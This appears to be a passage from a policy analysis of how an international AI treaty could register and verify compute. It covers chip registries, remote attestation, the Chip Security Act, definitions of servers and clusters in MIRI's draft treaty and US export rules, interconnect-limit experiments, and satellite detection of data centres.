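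A registry would also let states add stricter rules later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies chips with built-in devices for proving that their owners follow agreed rules. It argues for registering data-centre chips above a comparatively low threshold, because managing the list would cost little and inspectors could extend their oversight if small chips turned out more dangerous than expected. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* estimate that engineers could add security devices to existing chips in one to two years if states were already tracking those chips.

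However, a list of chips does not show which of them work together. The company's 8,000 entries could describe one machine for training a large model or a thousand servers that it rents to separate customers. The parties would also need information about networks, which a chip's entry does not contain.

### Existing chips, private owners and secrets

Chips sold before a registry began are its largest gap. Shavit wrote in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The number is now in the millions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census based on manufacturers' records and any existing government registries. Those records would help most with chips that large customers bought directly from the manufacturer, and least with chips that passed through several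 resellers.

Getting smuggled chips declared would be even harder. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) reports Grunewald and Fist's estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. A Chinese company that declared such chips honestly would give US prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. The parties could agree not to use declarations in export-control cases, but the US government might find that hard to accept.

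This gap would shrink with time. AI chips typically last only a few years, and new ones are faster, so unregistered chips would make up a falling share of the world's computing power. But a state could still keep a secret stock for the first years of an agreement.

Some chips belong to universities, small companies and individuals, who may not know that a rule applies to them. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they hold a small fraction of all chips. CNAS suggests that its inspection scheme could exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips, on a similar condition. A per-purchase exemption of that size would let a buyer collect whole servers one purchase at a time. An exemption based on the buyer's total holdings would be safer, but someone would have to add up those holdings.

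A national registry would also have limited legal authority over foreign owners. Convergence Analysis concluded that the United States could fairly easily require reports from its own manufacturers, but would have to greatly expand its export-control law to make foreign companies report sales between themselves. It expected allies to object to the reach of American surveillance. Under a treaty, each state would pass a law covering owners in its own territory, so the United States would not need this power.

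Companies would also worry about secrecy. A full registry would reveal each company's computing power to competitors and the location of its hardware to hostile armies. Baker points out that states have accepted comparable disclosures before, since almost all of them told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of missile bases. But he thinks states are less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI, because they treat AI security as a lower priority.

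A state could reduce what it reveals by keeping the full registry at home. It would give the other parties national totals and a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a short code computed from the entry that cannot be turned back into it. The state would have to mix a secret random number into each entry first, or the other parties could guess serial numbers until they found a match. When inspectors chose a site, the state would reveal the entries for that site and their random numbers. The inspectors would check these against the fingerprints, so the state could not rewrite the entries after learning where the inspectors were going.

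### MIRI's treatment of loose chips

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It sets lighter rules for "loose" chips, those outside clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A state would have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect anyone assembling a new cluster. This duty is much weaker than the chip location registry that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to MIRI, because it applies at the point of sale and the owner does not have to report where the chip goes afterwards.

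The notes consider requiring states to register and track all such chips and sales, but give two reasons for not going that far: few loose chips should remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the chips in clusters, and the treaty has other ways to discover new clusters, such as protection for whistleblowers.

The first reason depends on how many chips are in small holdings, which nobody has counted well. Two ordinary H100 servers total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so they do not count as a covered cluster. If 5,000 companies and university laboratories each had two of these servers, they would hold 80,000 H100s. According to the notes, data centres with fewer than 100 chips may also be quite difficult to find. A record of individual chips would help inspectors most with those holdings.

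The sales limit also has a small gap. On a literal reading, a sale of one H100 is not "in excess of" one H100-equivalent, so a patient buyer could assemble a cluster by buying chips one at a time, without any of the sales being monitored. This would not work with B200s, because each one is worth 2.3 H100-equivalents.

### Proving a chip's identity and location

Inspectors cannot visit every chip, so researchers have proposed checking some things remotely. Recent NVIDIA data-centre chips can prove their identity over a network, a process called attestation. During manufacture, NVIDIA stores a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. An inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the computer checks the signature against the certificate. A correct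 answer proves that the chip was switched on and reachable at that moment.

The time the answer takes also gives a rough location. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald explains that a trusted "landmark" server in a known place would send the signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second and have to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore, a reply within 5 milliseconds would place the chip less than 500 kilometres from the server, an area that includes Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

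Owners can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer. A computer in Malaysia could not answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen either, because it would still need the chip's signature. The weak point is the secret key, which Shavit warns skilled attackers might extract from a chip. An owner with a stolen key could produce valid answers from any ordinary computer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments should aim for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, rather than expect hardware that nobody can break into.

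Even when it works, this method shows only the general area where a chip is. That is enough for export controls, which are concerned with the country. It would be less useful for a treaty under which states keep their own chips, because a state could move 10,000 chips from a declared data centre to a secret hall 50 kilometres away and they would still pass. The method also cannot locate a chip that never entered the registry or one that the owner has disconnected. Some owners disconnect machines for good security reasons, so drafters could not treat a missing response as proof of cheating, although it could justify a visit.

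The parties would also have to trust whoever runs the servers and issues the certificates. NVIDIA's software, in development in late 2025, measures delays to servers that NVIDIA runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked the company whether such features could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems, which NVIDIA denies. An agreement would probably need jointly controlled servers, and Chinese manufacturers would have to build attestation into their chips on terms that US inspectors could check.

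### The US Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some of this for exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. An August version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism for verifying each covered chip's location to be in place before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a broader version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

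Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version of the act, which also accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories. The Commerce Department would have to choose one of the permitted mechanisms and impose it within a year of the act becoming law. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so owners could remove evidence before inspectors arrive.

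The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives privately said they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. CSET concluded in September that location signals would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

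On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that the software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US export-control agency. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about one for every 200 frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's world total.

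In early December, the act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed, people familiar with the talks told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Both chambers still had to vote on the final bill.

If the act becomes law and the Commerce Department chooses inventories, the United States will have something close to a chip registry for its exports. The requirement would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, which has more AI computing power than any other country. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting. Infobae notes that the present act would let the authorities locate a diverted chip but not switch it off.

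## Declaring servers and racks

Nearly every accelerator in use sits inside a server, so a treaty could have states declare servers instead of chips. Each entry would cover one server and list its contents. The company with 8,000 H100s would submit 1,000 entries, and if it moved a server to another hall, it would change one address instead of eight.

### Why operators work in servers

NVIDIA supplies the fastest version of the H100 to server builders on a ready-made board with eight chips, and customers order the finished server. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips in one server cost about $250,000. Companies normally keep individual records of equipment this expensive for insurance, tax and repairs.

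Export licensing is also based on the purchase. Under the US rules in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, an exporter of advanced AI chips, or of machines that contain them, must submit a purchase order or equivalent contract with the licence application. The Commerce Department then generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered.

Operators plan their buildings around servers too. NVIDIA's own eight-chip H100 server, the DGX H100, is about 36 centimetres high, weighs 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. A standard cabinet is tall enough for five, but one with a 40-kilowatt supply could power only three. The eight chips use at most 5.6 of the 10.2 kilowatts, and a meter on the server's power supply measures their power use together with that of everything else in the case.

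The builder gives each server a serial number. Most servers also contain a small management computer that can report this number over the network, often with a list of installed parts. An operator could therefore produce much of a declaration automatically. A useful entry would give:

- the builder, model and serial number of the server
- the type, number and serial numbers of its accelerators
- their total TPP and memory
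- the site, cabinet and position, with the owner and the operator if they differ

An eight-chip H100 server would total 126,592 TPP and 640 gigabytes of memory. The entry would need to include the exact version of the chip, because NVIDIA also sells the H100 as a plug-in card with about three-quarters of the speed. Eight of those cards equal about 6.1 H100-equivalents.

### Chips and computers in US export law

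The United States already controls chips and the machines that contain them under separate entries, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers. An October 2022 rule in the Federal Register introduced both controls. In the August 2026 version of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, entry 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components containing chips, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits" in 3A090.a. A chip meets those limits if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

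One H100 is enough to bring a server under 4A090. The entry also covers an eight-chip board without a case. A treaty that defined a server as a complete machine would not cover such boards.

However, 4A090 classifies a machine without measuring its total computing power. A gaming computer with one RTX 4090 falls under the same entry as a server with eight H100s, although the exporter of the gaming computer may qualify for a licence exception.

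Under US export controls, a computer's classification depends on the chip inside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) confirms that a chip excluded from 3A090 does not bring the computer containing it under 4A090. Treaty drafters could do the same by defining a declarable server as one that contains a declarable chip, which would leave them only one technical definition to revise as chips change.

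A server may also fall under a different export entry because of other features, such as encryption. The October 2023 rule in the Federal Register replaced a catch-all reference to other items above the limits with specific paragraphs in nine entries. Counting only machines exported under 4A090 could therefore miss identical hardware that exporters classified as encryption equipment.

The rules also use TPP in two ways. In 3A090, TPP is a property of one chip, but licence applications give the total for each exported item. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), for example, allows case-by-case review of some exports to China below 21,000 TPP. The rule uses the chip definition, so the H200 qualifies with 15,824. If the limit applied to whole servers, one with eight H200s would not qualify, because its total is about six times the limit. A treaty would have to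 specify whether each limit applies to a chip, a server or everything at a site.

Drafters could borrow these definitions without the licence requirements attached to them, which have been less stable. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the US government said in May 2025 it would rescind its worldwide licensing framework, but the framework was still in the regulations when the January 2026 change came out.

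### How much one server can do

A server with eight H100s equals 8 H100-equivalents. A server with eight B200s looks similar and also counts as one machine, but it equals about 18 H100-equivalents, because each B200 can perform about 2.25 quadrillion FP16 operations a second, compared with about 1 quadrillion for an H100.

Converting a server's advertised speed into H100 equivalents takes some care. NVIDIA advertises its eight-chip B200 system at 144,000 trillion operations a second, but that is the sparse speed for four-bit numbers. The dense speed is half that, 72,000 trillion. Multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 288,000, and dividing by the H100's 15,824 gives 18.2 H100 equivalents. Dividing the advertised speed by the H100's dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion would wrongly give 146.

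Slower chips widen the range. Eight H20s equal about 1.2 H100-equivalents by speed, and eight A100s equal about 2.5, so a count of servers is a poor measure of computing power.

A limit written as a number of servers would also go out of date. MIRI's threshold for a covered cluster, more than 16 H100-equivalents, allows two H100 servers but not one B200 server. A threshold of "more than two servers" would allow two B200 servers, or about 36 H100-equivalents.

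### Cards that owners add and remove

Some servers have a fixed set of chips, while others have slots for plug-in cards. Builders sell models with four, eight or ten slots, and customers can leave some empty. A technician can add or remove a card in minutes. If an operator declared an eight-slot server with two H100 cards and later filled the other six slots, the machine would have four times the computing speed under the same serial number. The operator could also remove the cards from 100 declared servers and use them elsewhere, and a count of servers would still come to 100.

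Repairs also change which chips a server contains. In the eight-chip boards, each H100 is a separate module that technicians can replace when it fails. The server keeps the same serial number, so after several years it might have few of its original chips.

Export controls have long covered upgrades. According to CustomsMobile, anyone applying to upgrade existing computers in certain countries, including China, must submit technical specifications, as they would for a new computer. An older entry, 4A003, controls computers by the combined speed of the whole machine. It also covers boards shipped separately if they are designed to combine processors so that their total speed exceeds a limit, but excludes boards for a product range whose largest configuration stays within that limit.

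A treaty could record how many accelerators a server can hold as well as how many it contains. An entry of "two of eight" would show inspectors that the operator could add six accelerators without a new server. Operators would also have a fixed period to report changes in the number or type of chips, and would have to list the new serial numbers after repairs.

Spare chips would need a separate entry. If the company with 8,000 H100s kept another 160 as replacements, it would have enough for 20 more servers, but a list of servers would not include those chips.

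### Trays, cabinets and whole systems

The word "server" is hardest to apply to rack-scale systems. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the 72 accelerators sit in 18 flat trays, four to a tray. Each tray has its own ordinary processors and runs its own operating system, so the staff who manage the software see 18 servers. But nine more trays hold switches that connect all 72 chips, and the whole cabinet shares its power supply and liquid cooling. NVIDIA markets it as a single machine that acts like one giant GPU. Depending on how "server" is defined, the cabinet could be declared as one entry or 18.

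Counting cabinets would give inconsistent results, because some operators have installed the same 72 chips across two cabinets with 36 in each. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers. The servers fill 12 cabinets, and four more cabinets contain only networking equipment. An inspector could reasonably count this as 48 servers, 16 cabinets, 12 cabinets with AI chips, or one system.

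The table below compares the computing speed of several systems at each level, calculated from the manufacturers' advertised dense speeds.

| System | One tray or server, in H100-equivalents | One cabinet with AI chips | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 10 (4 chips) | 182 (72 chips) | 182 (72 chips) |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 35 (4 chips) | about 640 (72 chips) | about 640 (72 chips) |
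| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 6 (8 chips) | 25 (32 chips) | about 300 (384 chips) |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | 9 (4 chips) | about 150 (64 chips) | about 21,500 (9,216 chips) |

Suppose a treaty required states to declare every server above 16 H100-equivalents. If "server" meant a tray, the GB200 NVL72 would be exempt, although a much less powerful eight-chip B200 server would have to be declared. If it meant a cabinet, the NVL72 would be more than 11 times over the threshold. Owners would therefore have good reason to dispute the definition.

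Counting whole systems has the opposite problem, since one entry could cover a cluster that fills a building. Google's largest Ironwood pod takes up 144 cabinets. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would start selling the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, in late 2026. At its advertised speed of 8 quintillion FP8 operations a second, one SuperPoD would equal about 4,000 H100s, or about 250 times MIRI's threshold for a covered cluster.

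### Using server entries as a form

These problems come from treating the number of servers as a measure of computing power. Server entries are still a practical way to fill in a declaration of chips or clusters, as long as the treaty does not set a threshold for individual servers.

Drafters could define a server as the smallest assembly that contains an accelerator and runs its own operating system. An ordinary eight-chip machine would have one entry in the declaration, the GB200 NVL72 would have 18 and the CloudMatrix 384 would have 48. A Cerebras machine with a single WSE-3 would also have one entry, with about 126 H100-equivalents. Each entry would include the cabinet and, for rack-scale systems, an identifier for the larger system. Inspectors could then add up the entries by cabinet, system or site, and choosing a small unit would not reduce the total.

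The system identifier would also help if an agreement limited connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to anything outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. To check this limit, inspectors would need to know which servers belonged to each group and where its outside connections were.

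The server's entry would provide the address for its eight serial numbers in a chip registry, and show which machines made up the total in a cluster declaration. Suppose the company with 1,000 H100 servers used 500 as one cluster and rented the other 500 to separate customers. Its declaration would list 4,000 H100-equivalents under the cluster and the other 4,000 under the site. If the company later connected all 1,000 servers, it would have to change the cluster name on 500 entries, but the serial numbers and chip totals would stay the same.

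## Declaring clusters: where one cluster ends

Declaring clusters requires a boundary test, which decides which chips belong to the same cluster, and a size test, which decides whether that cluster is large enough to declare. If the company with 8,000 H100s has one cluster, that cluster is 500 times the size of MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. If each of its 1,000 servers is a separate cluster, each cluster has only 8 H100s and the company has nothing to declare.

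### Published definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power to the US government. The order, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), included an interim definition to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. A cluster's machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and the cluster needed a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order did not name a number format, so the threshold is about 101,000 H100s in FP16 or half as many in FP8.

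"Transitively" means that if server A has a fast link to server B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link. Most servers connect through switches, so in practice the test treated all machines on the same fast network as one cluster.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). It raised the network speed to "greater than 300 Gbit/s" and dropped the words about a single data centre, so a cluster could have spanned several buildings. The department invited comments on the new wording but did not explain either change. The proposed regulation kept the phrase "data center networking", which a company might have read to mean equipment inside one data centre, but the department's summary of the condition has only "networking".

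Neither text is in force. Executive Order 14148 revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The proposed rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), seems to have gone no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not yet enacted in November 2024, and the revocation then removed the instruction on which it was based. The department had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, so a later administration could probably revive the definition without a new law.

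MIRI's draft treaty has a much wider definition, which no state has adopted. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips or networked cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are "physically co-located"
- the bandwidth between separate chassis adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s
- they "are networked to perform workloads together"

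The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has the same three conditions but measures size only by speed. Under the executive order, machines had to meet both the location and network conditions, whereas any one condition is enough under MIRI's definition.

Taken literally, the opening words of MIRI's definition make "any set of AI chips" above the threshold a covered cluster. A company with one H100 server in each of three distant cities would already have one, and the three conditions would be irrelevant. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this, because another article of the treaty lets owners keep smaller sets unmonitored as long as they do not combine or network them. Drafters could rule out the literal reading by deleting "any set of AI chips or".

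Other texts apply their limits to data centres, cloud providers or AI systems rather than to networks. The US export rule of November 2026 counts data centres together if they share work. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licences for data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 operations a second, or about 101 H100s. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that no AI system should run at more than 10^20 operations a second. Under this proposal, chips count together when they run the same system, wherever they are.

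| Text | What joins chips into one unit | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | One data centre, and a network over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations a second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | A network over 300 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 operations a second | Apparently never finalised |
| MIRI draft treaty | Same place, or over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |
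| US export rule, November 2026 | One data centre, or several that share work | 12 million TPP | In force |
| *A Narrow Path* | One data centre or cloud provider | 10^17 operations a second | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | One AI system | 10^20 operations a second | Proposal |

### Machines in the same place

Location is the easiest condition to check, because an inspector can visit an address and an owner cannot move a hall full of servers without trucks and technicians. The difficulty is deciding how large an area counts as one place.

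The executive order's "single datacenter" could have meant a building or a campus. Four neighbouring buildings with 30,000 H100s each would together have reached about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second, but each alone would have reached only 3 × 10^19. If each building counted as a separate data centre, a company with all four would have had nothing to report. Under the proposed rule, the four would have been one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

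MIRI's condition has the opposite fault, because chips in the same place count together even when nothing connects them. MIRI defines AI chips to include GPUs and other hardware that owners could repurpose for AI. An RTX 4090 gaming card counts as about a third of an H100, so 48 of them slightly exceed the threshold. A student residence where 48 people had gaming computers with this card would therefore be a covered chip cluster, and the state would have to declare it. Limiting the condition to chips that are individually declarable would remove most cases like this.

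A warehouse of boxed servers would count too, although they have neither power nor a network. Counting them is less clearly a mistake, because a buyer could install them within days and a definition based only on working networks would leave them out until then.

### Network speed

Inspectors can check a network by tracing cables and reading the speed of each port. MIRI's draft would help them by requiring each state to include the chips' "associated interconnects" in the register of clusters it submits. But the published definitions do not make clear which speed to measure.

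A rule could use the speed of a single link to decide where a cluster ends. H100 servers typically have a 400 Gbit/s port for each chip, which is above the 300 Gbit/s threshold in the proposed US rule. An operator could instead install two 200 Gbit/s ports per chip, and the network would carry just as much data without any link exceeding the threshold.

MIRI avoids this by adding the links together. Its definition counts the "sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", but does not specify which hosts to include. If the sum covers a whole group, 30 offices with ordinary 1 Gbit/s internet connections have 30 Gbit/s between them and count as networked. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so they probably meant the bandwidth between one chassis and another, or between one chassis and everything else, but a treaty would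 have to specify which hosts to include.

Drafters must also decide whether to define a cluster by its physical network or by the traffic its operator allows. An operator can set switches to block traffic between two groups of servers on the same physical network, and can reverse that setting in minutes. The physical network is harder to change and easier to inspect. However, cloud providers often connect most of the servers in a building to one network, so a definition based on the physical network would put hundreds of unrelated customers in one cluster.

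Cables can be changed faster than buildings. MIRI's draft would have states update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Connecting two groups of servers in different buildings moves no chips, so an owner could keep them separate on the day of an update and connect them the next morning without giving notice. Drafters could close this gap by also requiring notice of new links.

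### Joint work and common ownership

The parties care about whether chips work together on one job, which MIRI's third condition and the US export rule both address directly. Evidence of this would come mainly from the operator. Large clusters use scheduling software that assigns each job to particular machines and keeps a log, and network equipment can record which servers exchanged data. An operator who wanted to hide a joint training run could alter both kinds of record.

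A test based on joint work also takes effect late, because a new cluster has no jobs in its log and would be exempt until its first large training run. MIRI may intend its phrase "networked to perform workloads together" to cover machines that could work together as well as machines that do, but the difference would matter in a dispute. The test can also group too many machines together. Two servers in different countries that answer questions for the same chatbot share a job in an ordinary sense, although neither needs data from the other.

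Ownership alone is a poor way to draw the boundary. Company registers, contracts and invoices would show who owns what, but a large cloud company's data centres on several continents would count as a single cluster. Two companies could pool their machines for one training run and still count as separate clusters. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a plant site combines ownership with location. For AI hardware, this would separate unrelated neighbours, but a company could split one hall into several clusters by dividing it among its subsidiaries.

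Ownership is more useful for deciding who has to report. The executive order required whoever possessed the cluster to report it, which works poorly in shared buildings. If 20 tenants had each owned 6,000 H100s on one data centre's network, the chips would together have exceeded 10^20 operations a second, but none of the tenants would have possessed the whole cluster.

### MIRI's definition applied to six cases

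The table applies the three conditions to small holdings of eight-chip H100 servers. It assumes that there are no other AI chips nearby.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers in one building | 16 | No | The total must be more than 16 |
| Three servers in one building | 24 | Yes | Same place |
| Two buildings with one server each | 16 | No | Too small even if linked |
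| A campus of four buildings with two servers each, joined at 100 Gbit/s | 64 | Yes | Bandwidth over 25 Gbit/s |
| Ten tenants in one hall, with one server each | 80 | Yes | Same place |
| One customer renting two servers from each of three small cloud companies in different cities | 48 | Only if the servers work together | Joint work |

MIRI's definition covers sets "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents, while the exemption is for sets of "less than 16". Two H100 servers total exactly 16, so they are neither a covered cluster nor clearly exempt. Changing the exemption to "16 or fewer" would fix this. Even then, one RTX 4090 in an office upstairs would bring the building to 16.3, just over the threshold.

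With one server in each of two buildings, the connection makes no difference because the total is only 16. If the owner added a third server in a third building, the three would be one covered cluster if 100 Gbit/s links joined them. With 10 Gbit/s links, they would be exempt unless they worked together.

A single B200 server is already over the threshold, so two buildings with one server each would contain two covered clusters, or one if the owner linked them. The state has to declare the same chips either way. When every part of a holding is above the threshold, the cluster boundary affects only the number of entries. It decides whether a holding is declared only when some of the parts are below the threshold.

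The campus is covered because its buildings are linked. If "physically co-located" included a whole campus, the link would be irrelevant. MIRI's only example of co-location is three servers "residing in the same building", so a university with two servers in each of four unconnected buildings could not be sure whether they count as one cluster. The treaty could make this clearer by treating all machines under one roof or within, say, one kilometre of each other as being in the same place.

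The ten tenants in the hall might not know that the others have AI servers. MIRI's draft deals with this by putting the duty to declare on the state, which would have to collect the information from someone. The building's operator would be the obvious source if a national law required tenants to tell the operator how many accelerators they install. Each tenant would then face monitoring because of its neighbours' servers, and could avoid it by moving to a building where no other tenant has AI servers.

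If a customer runs one training job across three data centres, each owned by a different large cloud company, each data centre would already be a covered cluster, and the parts used for the job would form a fourth. The same chips would then be counted twice in the national total. Drafters could prevent this by assigning each chip to exactly one site and listing connections between sites separately.

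If each provider had only the two servers in the table, those servers could be covered only because they work on the same job. Each provider would see a third of that job, so inspectors would probably need the customer's records to establish that the three parts belonged together.

### Tests of interconnect limits

A bandwidth test relies on the assumption that chips connected only by a slow link cannot usefully train a model together. Researchers have begun to check this assumption while studying interconnect limits, or caps on the traffic between groups of chips. MIRI's draft treaty would let its technical body impose such caps so that inspectors could distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model for users.

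The idea relies on chips exchanging more data during training than during inference. In the most common form of large-scale training, many copies of the model work on different data, and at every step they exchange gradients, the corrections each copy calculates for the model's parameters. During inference, each copy can answer its own users without contacting the others.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much data a group of chips would need to exchange to train or run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, the group would have to send and receive a full set of gradients, about 1.34 terabytes, every ten seconds or so. A group of 72 chips running the model for users would need to transfer only about 1.4 megabytes of text a second, roughly 200,000 times less.

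In a project that Scher of MIRI supervised, they also connected two servers, each with two A100s, through a 100 Gbit/s link and measured the traffic between them. The traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second while the servers trained two small models. It was around 10 kilobytes a second when they generated text, and image generation produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second.

These results weaken the case for MIRI's limit of 25 Gbit/s. The training traffic averaged 16 to 24 Gbit/s, so a link just below that limit could have carried it, though more slowly because the traffic came in bursts. If the bursts filled the 100 Gbit/s link and the chips waited for each one, a 25 Gbit/s link would have made the training runs roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as long.

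A slow link is a greater obstacle for a large model, but developers can work around it. At 25 Gbit/s, one exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take about seven minutes, far too long if the chips must do it every ten seconds. A method called DiLoCo has each group of chips train separately for many steps and then combine the results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. If a DeepSeek-sized model needed a seven-minute exchange only once every 500 ten-second steps, training would take about 9% longer. Each group would have to hold its own copy of the model, which MIRI's memory limit is intended to make difficult.

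Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a cap of 1 to 10 Mbit/s, at most 1/2,500 of the speed in MIRI's cluster definition. They conclude that a cap of one megabyte (8 megabits) a second would stop the training runs they tested from finishing in a reasonable time. At that speed, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks. Their monitoring software also detected the DiLoCo run, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

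A definition of "networked" could not use a number as low as 10 Mbit/s. Many home internet connections are faster than that, so almost every AI chip in the world would belong to one cluster. A cap of this kind has to be a rule for declared sites, and the treaty would need a separate, higher figure to decide which chips count together.

The cap would also need adjusting for different sites. The estimate of 1.4 megabytes a second for 72 chips is slightly above 10 Mbit/s, so a busy inference service could break the rule without training anything. Loading a model onto the chips at a practical speed also breaks it, since a 70-billion-parameter model in FP16 would take about 39 hours to load at one megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for such transfers, for example by having the operator load models from a server that the inspectors trust.

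Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their experiment is a weak basis for treaty limits. It used four GPUs and small models, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the results. They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, and which uses far more inference than ordinary training. They also left out methods that change only a small share of a model's parameters. Both need less communication and might fit under the cap. Limits built into network equipment would be harder to falsify than software reports, and they mention a separate 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits the traffic of individual server trays in this way.

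Until someone tests these methods at a realistic scale, drafters should not let a slow connection exempt chips from declaration. An operator that caps traffic between servers could still qualify for lighter monitoring. In the hall with ten tenants, for example, the operator could limit traffic between the tenants' servers using equipment sealed by inspectors, who could then treat the ten as separate users. The servers would stay in the declaration, because the operator could remove the equipment and connect them all.

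## What inspectors and satellites can count

Inspectors can check a declaration only against things they can observe or find in records. A satellite image shows buildings and their cooling equipment, while company and customs records show how many chips changed hands. Someone has to open a server or query it electronically to learn how many accelerators it holds.

### Looking for data centres from outside

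The clearest outside sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. One of the three facility sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten compared has 10,000 H100s and draws about 10 megawatts. Operators normally remove that much heat with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building needs only about 2,000 square metres, or 45 metres on each side. A building that small with so much cooling equipment looks odd in a satellite image. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

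A facility with 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt, and its operator can cool it with air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, with the type of air-conditioning unit that 43% of US commercial buildings use.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres worldwide above this power | Satellite detection, if nobody hides the site |
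|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Unreliable |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Does not work |

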